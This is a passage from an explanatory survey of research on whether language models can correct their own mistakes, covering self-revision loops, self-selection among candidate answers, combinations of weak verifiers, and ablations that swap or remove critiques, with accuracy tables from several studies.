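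The last experiment by Huang and colleagues returned to a writing task from the Self-Refine paper. The model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts, and its score was the percentage of them that appeared. Madaan and colleagues had reported that self-revision raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. Their first prompt didn't clearly say that the passage had to include every concept, whereas the feedback step asked the model to look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph that included all the concepts, the first drafts scored 81.8%. Revising those drafts with the original self-correction prompts brought the total to seven model calls and lowered the score to 75.1%.

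A fair before-and-after test therefore needs at least these controls:

- **No oracle labels.** Researchers can use the known answers to mark the results, but the loop must not use them to choose which answers to revise or when to stop.
- **Equal cost.** The loop should compete with a cost-matched baseline, such as a majority vote over as many responses.
- **An equally informative first prompt.** Whatever the critique prompt reveals about the task, or permits the model to do, the first prompt should too.

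Kamoi and colleagues applied similar criteria to the wider literature in their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They distinguish whether a model can correct itself using only its own abilities from whether outside information can improve on the *best possible* first response. Improving on a carelessly prompted draft doesn't pass the second test. They found no earlier work that showed successful self-correction on general tasks using feedback from a prompted model. They did find success with reliable external feedback, with large-scale fine-tuning, and on a few unusually favourable tasks, such as those where the model can check parts of its response separately.

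### Gains on problems that are easy to check

That conclusion predates most of the models now in use. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five newer ones in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026): Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro. (Gemini Pro was version 3 on some tasks and 2.5 on others, because the preview version was withdrawn midway.) Each model revised its own answers once, without tools or labels.

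The biggest gains came on logical satisfiability, where a model can check a true-or-false assignment in one pass. On 234 such problems, revision raised accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, 60.7% to 82.9% for Flash Lite, 75.6% to 93.6% for Haiku, 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek, and 97% to 100% for Gemini Pro. It turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of all problems. Mistral, the worst case, lost 5 of its 81 right answers, where a random redraw would have spoiled about 53. The models were clearly selecting right assignments over wrong ones without any outside signal.

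It is less clear whether the critiques also guided the repairs. If a perfect critic flagged the wrong answers and the model simply tried those questions again from scratch, its correction rate would equal the accuracy of its first answers, which was 76% for Haiku, 79% for DeepSeek and 61% for Flash Lite. These models corrected 74%, 68% and 58% of their errors. Good verdicts followed by fresh attempts could therefore explain their gains, although real fresh attempts would do somewhat worse than this estimate because some questions are harder than others. Mistral is the exception, correcting 50% of its errors against an estimate of 35%. The critiques might have guided its revisions, but the revision prompt told the model to check the conditions one by one and the first prompt didn't, so Mistral may just have benefited from better instructions.

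Stav and colleagues ran no majority vote or compute-matched baseline and leave such comparisons to future work, so their results don't show whether two or three fresh attempts would have done as well as the loop. A vote would be awkward for satisfiability, since one problem can have many solutions. A better baseline would be several fresh attempts, with the model checking each. In practice, a short program can check an assignment without error, so that step doesn't need a language model.

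On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle, the gains depended on question format. All five models improved on the open-ended questions, with DeepSeek improving the most, from 35.3% to 47.0%. On the multiple-choice questions, Mistral and Haiku scored slightly lower and Gemini Pro gained one point. Only DeepSeek and Flash Lite made statistically significant gains there, of about four points and six points respectively.

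The first prompt for these puzzles required a short answer or a single letter, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompt revealed nothing new about the task, but room to reason is itself an advantage. It should help most on puzzles that need a lot of reasoning, and across the 23 kinds of puzzle, the gain had a correlation of 0.54 with the amount of reasoning required. The unequal prompts can't be the whole explanation, though, because they were also used for the multiple-choice questions, where the gains were small. The gains also had a correlation of 0.65 with how easy the answers were to check, as rated by two other language models, and ease of checking was only weakly related to the amount of reasoning required.

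On 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0% after revision, a statistically significant improvement. The model corrected 30 of its 173 wrong answers but changed 17 of its 27 right answers to wrong ones. Because it started below chance, switching every answer to a random alternative would also have raised its accuracy, to about 22% if every question had five options.

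### Losses on problems that models already solve

Another test from 2026 gave a much gloomier result. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, studied repeated self-revision in seven models on GSM8K, on the harder MATH problems and on StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. The others lost accuracy, GPT-5 among them. (The abstract counts seven models, yet the three that held up and the five that lost make eight.)

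Liu and Meng found that a damage rate of about 0.5% separated the models that maintained their accuracy from those that lost it. The threshold formula may explain this cutoff, since a model that is right 95% of the time and corrects 10% of its errors breaks even at a damage rate of 0.53%. A model that is right only 60% of the time and corrects the same share of its errors could spoil almost 7% of its right answers and still break even. The 0.5% cutoff is therefore likely to hold only for models that already do very well on the questions.

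Liu and Meng also changed the prompt for one model, GPT-4o-mini, so that it had to verify its answer before revising. Its damage rate fell from 2% to zero, and revision now raised accuracy by 0.2 points instead of lowering it by 6.2. A damage rate of 2% can lower accuracy by at most two points per round, so the original loss must have built up over at least four rounds. The comparison is good evidence that the original prompt caused the damage. But a gain of 0.2 points is hardly better than keeping the first answers, which takes no extra computation. Liu and Meng accept that real gains require a higher correction rate, which they think probably has to come from training.

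*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (September 2026) covers 29 models with openly available weights, in 82 combinations of model and question set. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim.

Accuracy can fall after revision even when a model's self-critique helps it identify wrong answers. BoolQ isolates this ability because its questions are yes-or-no, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it. Llama-3.1-70B changed 35% of its wrong answers and 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points because right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than eight to one.

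For eleven of the models, the study kept the first BoolQ answers fixed and varied the revision prompt, from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to switch. All five prompts lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and the prompts that encouraged switching added more errors than corrections.

The study also trained a small classifier to decide, from the first answer alone, whether to ask for a revision. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 80.8% of BoolQ questions at first and 72.3% when it always revised, but 86.0% when the classifier decided. This suggests that some useful revisions can be separated from harmful ones. But the classifier learned from examples with known answers, and the paper treats these results as exploratory because it can't be confirmed from its records that the training and test questions were always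 separate.

An unchanged score can also be misleading. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision because the revision step almost always kept the previous answer. It often did so by default, because the model had given no explicit verdict.

### Gains from a weak start

The most striking gain in the September study was Llama-3.1-8B's rise on GSM8K from 17.4% to 43.0%. But Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, found that the same model answered 81.6% of GSM8K problems correctly on its first try, so even the revised answers in the September study were only about half as accurate. The September study's protocols differed from model to model, and one run allowed only 256 tokens per answer and left out the model's usual chat format. Similar settings may have lowered the accuracy of Llama's first answers too. A second attempt at a badly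 posed question can produce a large gain even if the model has no skill at finding errors.

Tie and colleagues' own benchmark, CorrectBench, has a similar weakness. It compares eleven correction methods on seven question sets, with about 100 questions from each. Self-Refine raised average accuracy across several models from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. An initial score below that suggests a fault in the prompt or the scoring, and much of the gain may come from correcting that fault.

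The benchmark includes one useful comparison, a single prompt that asks the model to reason step by step. On GSM8K, this prompt scored 92.0%, against 91.7% for Self-Refine and 86.5% for the basic prompt, so critique had no advantage over step-by-step reasoning. On MATH, Self-Refine scored 81.8%, against 72.6% for step-by-step reasoning and 75.1% for the basic prompt. Better instructions don't explain that difference, but extra attempts might, and Tie and colleagues report no majority vote that would test this. These comparisons are not enough to support their conclusion that modern models are increasingly capable of genuine self-correction.

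Tie and colleagues found mixed results for reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, had some of the highest first scores and gained almost nothing from further correction. They think that it already does much of the checking before it answers. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, improved considerably on most question sets, but its first scores were implausibly low, such as 19.9% on simple Python exercises.

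### Why the studies disagree

Differences in the accuracy of first answers explain much of the disagreement among studies. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) includes a test of Self-Refine with four models on hard mathematics problems, where 42% of the first answers were right. Revision corrected 17.3% of the wrong answers and made 4.5% of the right ones wrong, which raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points. If 90% of the first answers had been right, revision at the same rates would have lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

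The same pattern appears across studies when the results are split into wrong answers corrected and right answers made wrong. The last two columns show the ratio of these two rates and the ratio needed for accuracy to stay the same.

| Run | First accuracy | Correction rate | Damage rate | Change in points | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, satisfiability (Stav and colleagues) | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | +30.3 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
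| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam (Stav and colleagues) | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | +6.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K (*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*) | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | +25.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*) | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | −1.1 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K (*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*) | 92.5% | 27% | 3% | −0.3 | 10.7 | 12.3 |

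The change in accuracy is a poor way to rank how well these models revise. Phi-4 lost accuracy even though it had the best ratio of corrections to damage, while DeepSeek gained accuracy with the worst ratio.

A newer, more accurate model can correct a smaller share of its errors than an older one. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that GPT-3.5, which was right 66% of the time, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time corrected only 16.7%. A plausible reason is that a strong model's few remaining errors are harder to fix. Better models also have a higher threshold to clear.

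Newer models may turn fewer of their right answers into wrong ones when they revise. In one round of revision on GSM8K in 2023, GPT-4 spoiled between 8 and 17 of its 191 right answers, or 4% to 9%, compared with 2.5% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The comparison is rough because Phi-4 often reached its length limit before it finished reasoning, in both first answers and revisions.

The effect of revision varies widely by task. In experiments by Stav and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its 177 right answers on satisfiability problems to wrong ones, but it did so with 38% of its right answers on multiple-choice puzzles and 17 of 22 on Humanity's Last Exam. The prompts also varied by task, which may explain part of the difference. But the model can check a satisfiability answer mechanically, which it usually can't do for an expert-level question about chemistry or history.

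## Can a model pick the best of its own candidate answers?

Revision combines two abilities, judging an answer and writing a better one. To test judgment alone, researchers give a critic a fixed set of candidate answers to each problem and ask it to choose one. The critic doesn't rewrite anything, so any gain must come from selection.

A random pick from the pool of candidates is right as often as the generator is, so a critic that does no better has contributed nothing. The critic should also beat a majority vote, which uses the pool without a critic. The critic's accuracy can't exceed the share of problems with at least one right candidate, which papers call coverage, or Pass@*k* for *k* candidates.

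Suppose a model answers the gift-bag problem ten times. Five candidates deduct the absentees twice and give $18, three give the correct $24, one gives $32 and one gives $9. A random pick is right 30% of the time. The vote returns $18, and more samples in the same proportions would make that outcome more certain. Now suppose a critic accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A random pick from the candidates it accepts is right about 60% of the time, and a vote among them is right more than 80% of the time.

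That calculation assumes the critic is equally likely to reject any wrong answer. If the critic misreads the problem the same way the generator did, it may accept every $18 and every $24 and reject only the other two answers. A random pick among the accepted answers is then right three times in eight, and a vote among them still returns the wrong answer, $18.

### More samples, the same choices

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) compared how often a model produces at least one right answer with how often a selection method picks a right one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each of 128 MATH problems 10,000 times. At least one answer was right on 82.9% of problems with 100 answers per problem, and on 98.44% with 10,000. The paper tested selection by majority vote, by the top score from a reward model (a separate model trained to score answers), and by a vote weighted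 by those scores. From 100 to 10,000 answers per problem, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The generator never judged its own answers, so the experiment shows the limits of voting and of one reward model, but not of self-critique.

The ceiling needs careful interpretation because a lucky guess counts as a right answer. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that was right on 0.27% of its attempts at MATH, reached a ceiling of 57% with 10,000 attempts per problem, and luck probably explains much of that. Brown and colleagues checked for luck in the larger Llama model by reading 105 of its correct answers to GSM8K problems. The reasoning was sound in over 90% of them, even on problems that the model rarely solved. A good critic could therefore have looked for sound reasoning when choosing an answer, at least in school arithmetic.

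### Drawing until a checker says yes

Rejection sampling draws answers until a checker accepts one, so its accuracy can't exceed that of the accepted answers, however large the budget. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit for programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*.

One study used the standard HumanEval and MBPP tests to decide which programs to accept, then checked the accepted programs against much larger sets of tests. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the larger sets. For several of these models, this happened so often that even unlimited attempts would not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

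Stroebl and colleagues' formal model shows why accuracy can also fall as the loop continues. It divides tasks into easy and hard, with values fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Llama solves the easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The checker accepts every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If it accepts the first attempt, the program is right 84% of the time. But a rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, so an accepted second attempt is right only 58% of the time, and an accepted third only 42%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts. When the researchers assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted.

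These checkers were tests written by people, and they never rejected a correct program. A model critic would probably reject some correct programs, so it would need more draws to reach an accepted answer. But a critic that sees the whole pool only has to score the correct candidate above the others, so it doesn't need a reliable threshold.

### Gemini as its own judge

The strongest evidence that a model can pick the best of its own answers comes from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as both generator and critic. The model wrote 200 candidate answers per question, then checked each one up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the answer as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, searched for errors, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. Each candidate's score was the average of these verdicts.

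If the three best candidates scored within 5% of one another but gave different answers, the model compared them in pairs. It looked for the points where two solutions diverged and decided which was right at each. The model compared each pair 100 times, and the candidate with the most wins was chosen without using known answers.

The percentages of right answers were as follows. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and LiveBench is a collection of recent test questions.

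| Questions | One answer | Vote among 200 | Self-selection from 200 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 6.7 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| MATH (500) | 85.2 | 92.0 | 93.4 | 99.0 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 52.0 | 59.0 | 67.5 | 82.0 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 45.0 | 53.6 | 69.3 | 97.9 |

Self-selection beat the vote on all four sets and closed between 20% and 57% of the gap between the vote and the ceiling. On one AIME question, which closely resembles the ten-candidate example, 124 of 200 candidates gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The critic's average score was 0.98 for the correct candidate, 0.76 for the best-scoring wrong answer and 0.36 for the answer 1.

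Each figure comes from a single run, and the AIME gain is only four more right answers on fifteen questions. The 22 extra right answers on LiveBench Reasoning are better evidence. The pairwise comparisons also mattered a great deal. Without them, self-selection scored 457 out of 500 on MATH, slightly below the vote's 460. Zhao and colleagues think comparison works because a disagreement between two solutions indicates where an error might be, and models are poor at finding errors without that hint.

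On questions with at least one right candidate, the critic also chose correctly more often as the number of candidates grew, even though it had more wrong answers to reject. The researchers' explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to include a right answer with a well-argued solution, which is easier to recognise than a right answer with gaps in its reasoning.

### What the checking costs

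Self-selection among 200 answers costs more than a vote among 200 answers, so comparing the two isn't a cost-matched test. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full self-selection procedure uses 130 million tokens per AIME question, or about $650 at the prices of the time. Discarding weak candidates early lowers this to about $200.

Their results do include some evidence about how the two methods compare at equal spending. Raising the vote from 200 answers to 1,000 hardly changed its accuracy, so a larger vote would not have caught up. They also had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much cheaper model, judge Pro's candidate answers, which cut the total cost to roughly that of a 500-answer vote. Flash chose correctly on 7 of 15 AIME questions and 84 of 140 reasoning questions, compared with 3 and 73 for the 1,000-answer vote. The vote was ahead by four questions on MATH and by one on LiveBench Math. At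 similar cost, then, the critic beat the vote only on the two sets where voting did worst, and this critic was a different model from the generator.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, made cost the subject of their experiments. They count the cost of *S* solutions with *V* checks each as

$$C(S,V) = S(1+\lambda V)$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of a check relative to a solution. With 32 checks per solution, each twice as long as the solution, one checked candidate costs as much as 65 unchecked ones. A comparison at equal numbers of solutions conceals this. In one such comparison, checking matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions, but once the checks counted towards the budget, it needed eight times as much computation.

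The pattern held for every model they tried. The table shows how much computation checking needed, relative to the vote, to match the vote's best result and then to beat it by the stated amount.

| Model and questions | To match the vote | To beat it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to check, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to check, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | almost double |
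| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to check, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The first three rows aren't pure self-selection, because those critics learned from checks that GPT-4o wrote while it could see the correct solution. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judged their own answers without such training. Their gains are small. A 1.7% gain on the 128 MATH problems is about two problems.

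With the same small amount of compute, self-selection is less accurate than voting. It becomes more accurate only after voting's accuracy has levelled off, which happened at around 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. The extra compute is most worthwhile on hard problems, where the right answer is more often in the minority.

When there is enough compute to check solutions, the number of solutions should still grow faster than the number of checks per solution. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew in proportion to the compute budget raised to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution to the budget raised to the power 0.39. A tenfold increase in compute therefore calls for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

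All these generators are well behind the best models of 2026, and a better critic could do better against voting. Llama-3.1-8B trained to check answers needed up to 16 times less computation to reach the same accuracy as the same model without that training. Voting requires answers that can match exactly, such as a number or an option letter. For an essay or a proof, there may be no matching answers to count, so a critic has to be compared with a random pick instead.

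### Which models gain, and on which tasks

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured self-selection across several families of base models, which had not yet been trained further to become assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked each answer once. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the answers the model kept with the accuracy of all its answers. They call the difference the generation-verification gap, which is verifier gain with the generator as its own critic. They also divided the gain on each question by the room left for improvement, because strong generators can make only small gains.

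The smallest models gained nothing on GSM8K and MATH under nearly every checking method, although they could solve some of the problems. When models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gain rose steadily with training compute. The absolute gain showed no such trend, which would be expected if larger models make fewer errors and the remaining ones are harder to spot.

Filtering produced almost no gain on trivia questions for models of any size. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering changed this by less than a percentage point. That fits the argument that checking a recalled fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

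On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from filtering their own answers, even though a completed grid is easy to check. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. As Stechly and colleagues had warned, a check that is easy in principle doesn't help a model that can't carry it out. Song and colleagues suspect that smaller models could check arithmetic because they had seen such checking in training, but had seen little checking of Sudoku.

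The study measures these gains against a random pick and doesn't compare them with a majority vote. The gains also shrink when the model trains on the answers it accepts, falling nearly to zero on GSM8K within two or three rounds. This training made single answers more accurate, but it reduced the share of questions for which a large sample contained at least one right answer. The researchers suggest that the model fails to recognise rare right answers, so the training makes it less likely to produce them.

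Different checking methods caught different errors. Qwen-2 72B gained 2.1 to 2.5 points from each of three methods used alone, and 3.7 points when it kept only answers that passed all three.

### Combining many weak checkers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines the verdicts of 33 openly available models on candidate answers. Some are reward models, and others are language models prompted to act as judges. A plain average of their scores works poorly because some models are much more accurate than others, so Weaver estimates each model's accuracy and gives more weight to the better ones. It uses known answers for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often candidates are right.

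The estimates come from how often the checkers agree. Weaver first turns every score into a yes or no and discards the least useful checkers. It then assumes that, among right answers and among wrong answers, one checker's verdict reveals nothing about another's. In a simple case, half the candidates are right and checker $i$ judges right and wrong answers equally well, with accuracy $a_i$. Two checkers then agree with probability $P_{ij}$, where

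$$2P_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Three checkers give three such equations, which are enough to solve for their three accuracies if each checker is better than chance. For example, if the first and second agree on 74% of candidates, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70% respectively. A yes from the first checker then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 9, and a yes from the third multiplies them by about 2.3.

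The method can overestimate the accuracy of checkers that make the same mistakes. Suppose the second and third checkers have the same accuracies as before but share many errors, so that they agree on 80% of candidates. The equations now give an accuracy of 97% for the second checker and 75% for the first, even though the first is actually more accurate. Real checkers do share some errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding checkers brought diminishing gains, which they attribute partly to correlated biases on hard questions.

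Weaver nevertheless did very well. With 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B, these were the average scores on MATH500, GPQA Diamond and two sets of exam questions:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Ceiling | 91.9% |

Weaver closed almost four-fifths of the gap between the vote and the ceiling. Self-verification, in which one model judges the candidates alone, did no better than taking the first answer. (The paper gives self-verification's average as 66.9%, though the four scores it lists average 68.2%.) This result is much worse than Gemini's. It is also worse than the same Llama model's result in the experiments by Singhi and colleagues, where the model overtook the vote after enough checks. How well a model selects among its own answers evidently depends a good deal on how it checks them.

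Weaver may not be fully independent of known answers. One refinement groups questions by the proportion of candidate answers that are correct. Calculating that proportion normally requires an answer key, so any gain from the grouping would depend on having one.

Weaver used far more computation than the vote because it ran all the checkers. The researchers then trained a small model, with 400 million parameters, to imitate the combined scores. On GPQA Diamond it beat the vote by 23.2% while adding only 0.57% to the computation needed to generate the candidates. That figure leaves out the computation used to train the model. The researchers trained it on 80% of the questions in each set and tested it on the other 20%, so it may do less well on unfamiliar kinds of question.

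## What happens when the critique is removed, weakened or swapped

Scores before and after revision don't show whether the critique had anything to do with the change. A more direct test keeps the drafts and the reviser the same and changes only the critique. For Christina's gift bags, the reviser could receive any of these:

- a matched critique, which points out that the 0.75 already allows for absent guests
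- a generic critique, which says only that the answer is wrong and needs another look
- an irrelevant critique, written for a different problem, such as the price of a month's yogurt
- no critique, just a request to improve the answer.

If the reviser does as well with the last three as with the first, the content of the critique wasn't correcting errors.

Each weaker version has a drawback as a control. A generic critique still implies that the draft has failed, which is useful to the reviser if true. An irrelevant critique has the length and tone of a real one but may mislead the reviser. Leaving the critique out saves a model call, so the two loops no longer use the same amount of compute.

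If removing, weakening or swapping the critique makes no difference, either the critique was bad or the reviser couldn't use a good one. To find out which, researchers have to try a better critique or a better reviser.

### GPT-4 with its own critic and with a perfect one

Stechly and colleagues tested the parts of the loop in this way with a 2023 version of GPT-4. They used graph colouring and three other kinds of problem that a simple program can check without error. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange a set of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same planning problems with the familiar words disguised, so an action might be called "succumb".

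GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind, with up to 15 rounds of feedback. Each new prompt included all the earlier guesses and the feedback on them. The researchers then replaced GPT-4's critiques with the checking program's, reduced the detail of that feedback, and finally removed it, so that GPT-4 just answered the original question again until the program accepted an answer. These are the percentages solved:

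| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 as its own critic | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Checker reports right or wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Checker reports the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Checker reports every error | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| No feedback, up to 15 fresh attempts, checker picks | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
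| No feedback, up to 25 fresh attempts, checker picks | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Majority vote among 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

As a critic, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans. It accepted 4% of the valid colourings and 6.5% of the invalid ones, so its verdicts did not help tell them apart. Its verdicts on colourings were still correct 72% of the time, because most of the proposed colourings were invalid and it rejected nearly everything. A loop with such a critic discards correct answers and keeps revising until it runs out of rounds, often ending with a worse answer.

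The Game of 24 result is harder to explain. In a test of its judgement, GPT-4 accepted 79% of right expressions and only 10% of wrong ones. If 5% of fresh guesses are right, about 29% of the guesses such a critic accepts should be right, yet the loop finished at 3%. The written critiques may have done harm, since they often suggested incorrect answers. GPT-4 may also judge its own guesses less well than the test expressions, a quarter of which were right. Its verdicts didn't always follow from its arithmetic either. Of the expressions that equalled 24, it calculated 81.6% correctly but accepted only 79.1%.

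The checking program raised scores on every kind of problem. Like an oracle label, it shows whether an answer is correct, but it also works on new problems that nobody has solved. Stechly and colleagues credit CRITIC, an earlier method in which a model uses tools to critique its answers, as the first work to report that self-critique can do worse than sound verification.

Once the program decided when to stop, the detail of its feedback made almost no difference on three of the four kinds of problem. Naming the errors changed the score by four points at most, and sometimes lowered it. Fresh attempts with no feedback did about as well on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. They did somewhat worse on the Game of 24 with 15 attempts, but with 25 they beat every form of feedback on all three. They are also cheaper per attempt, because the prompt doesn't grow as the guesses pile up. The majority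 vote had 15 attempts too and gained almost nothing, so attempts without a reliable way of choosing among them were not enough. (Voting was at a disadvantage here, since these problems can have many right answers.)

Blocksworld is an exception to the paper's general conclusion that the level of feedback matters little, and the paper gives it too little attention. Naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, 15 points above the score from even 25 fresh attempts, so directed revision had a large effect. The same kind of feedback did not help on Mystery Blocksworld, although the checker was just as exact and the problems had the same structure. GPT-4 could apparently act on a correct diagnosis when it was about blocks and tables, but not when it was worded in terms that made no sense.

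### Leaving the critique out

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to summarize one aspect of a text, criticize the summary and rewrite it. They also trained the models to rewrite a summary directly, without seeing a critique. In one example with a critique, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, the model's critique is that the summary should mention the setting is a video game, and the rewrite adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft.

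Rewriting helped the larger models with or without a critique, but did not help the small ones. Critiques improved answers more than direct rewriting did when the researchers sampled several critiques and selected a good one. That advantage could come from the selection rather than the critiques. Ruling this out would require also selecting the best of several direct rewrites, using the same amount of compute.

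Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer had a flaw with how well it could describe the flaw. The same model was trained on both tasks, so it should have been able to describe any flaw it could detect. They found no clear trend of critiques catching up with judgements as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. If so, removing the written critique but keeping the verdict may lose less than expected.

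In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) varied the sizes of the generator, critic and reviser separately, using Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 models. The five tasks were planning meetings, summarizing news, solving logic-grid puzzles, making programs faster and writing a missing sentence in a story. As a baseline, they removed the critic, so the reviser received the draft but no critique.

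Adding the smallest critic, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, improved on this baseline in all five tasks. The average gain was about 10 points on meeting plans, 9 to 11 on program speed, 8 on logic puzzles, 5 on summaries and 4 on story sentences. This comparison is better evidence for critique than a before-and-after score because both versions got a second attempt.

The study doesn't quite establish that the content of the critiques caused the gain. The version with a critic made three model calls, while the baseline made two. Each reply could be up to 700 tokens long, so adding the critic also raised the maximum output from 1,400 to 2,100 tokens. The extra reasoning may help regardless of the critique's content. Swapping in a generic critique, or one from another problem, would have tested this, but the study did neither.

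Making the critic larger helped little. Meeting-planning scores varied by 9 points across critic sizes when the generator and reviser were the largest Qwen3 models, and by 32 points across reviser sizes. Program-speed scores varied by 4 and 50 points, respectively. The researchers graded samples of critiques by hand and found that the smallest and largest critics misled the reviser about equally often. On logic puzzles, 36% of the smallest critic's comments and 30% of the largest critic's were misleading.

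The larger critic's main advantage was finding more errors. In one meeting plan, Ronald needs 75 minutes but gets only 60, and Nancy's meeting starts before she is available. The small critic identified only the problem with Ronald's meeting, while the large one identified both. The modest gain in final scores suggests that the reviser often failed to use the additional findings.

### Giving the reviser the wrong critique

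*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) includes the controls missing from that study. The tasks came from WritingBench, a collection of writing assignments scored by an automatic evaluator. Qwen3-8B wrote and revised the drafts, and every version of the experiment used the same drafts, revision prompt and settings. The drafts scored 72.33 on average.

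| Feedback given to the reviser | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | 1.01 |
| Trained critic, critique of a different draft | 72.88 | 0.55 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 73.82 | 1.49 |
| Trained critic, critique of this draft | 75.11 | 2.78 |

A second attempt alone produced about a third of the best result. The rest depended on giving each draft its own critique, since revising with critiques that the researchers had shuffled among the drafts helped less than revising with none. Shuffling is a particularly good control because it preserves the number, length and style of the critiques and removes only their connection to the drafts.

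The critic that succeeded was trained specifically for this reviser. The untrained critic, though fifteen times larger, raised the score only about half a point above the no-critique version. On this task, most of the apparent gain from an ordinary prompted critique, as in Self-Refine, would therefore come from the second attempt itself. The scores also come from an automatic evaluator rating open-ended writing, so a higher score needn't mean fewer errors.

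The same kind of swap is possible in training data. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answer questions. A larger model criticized the answers and wrote corrected versions. The small model then learned to produce the corrected answer from the question, its own draft and the critique. In tests, it saw only the question.

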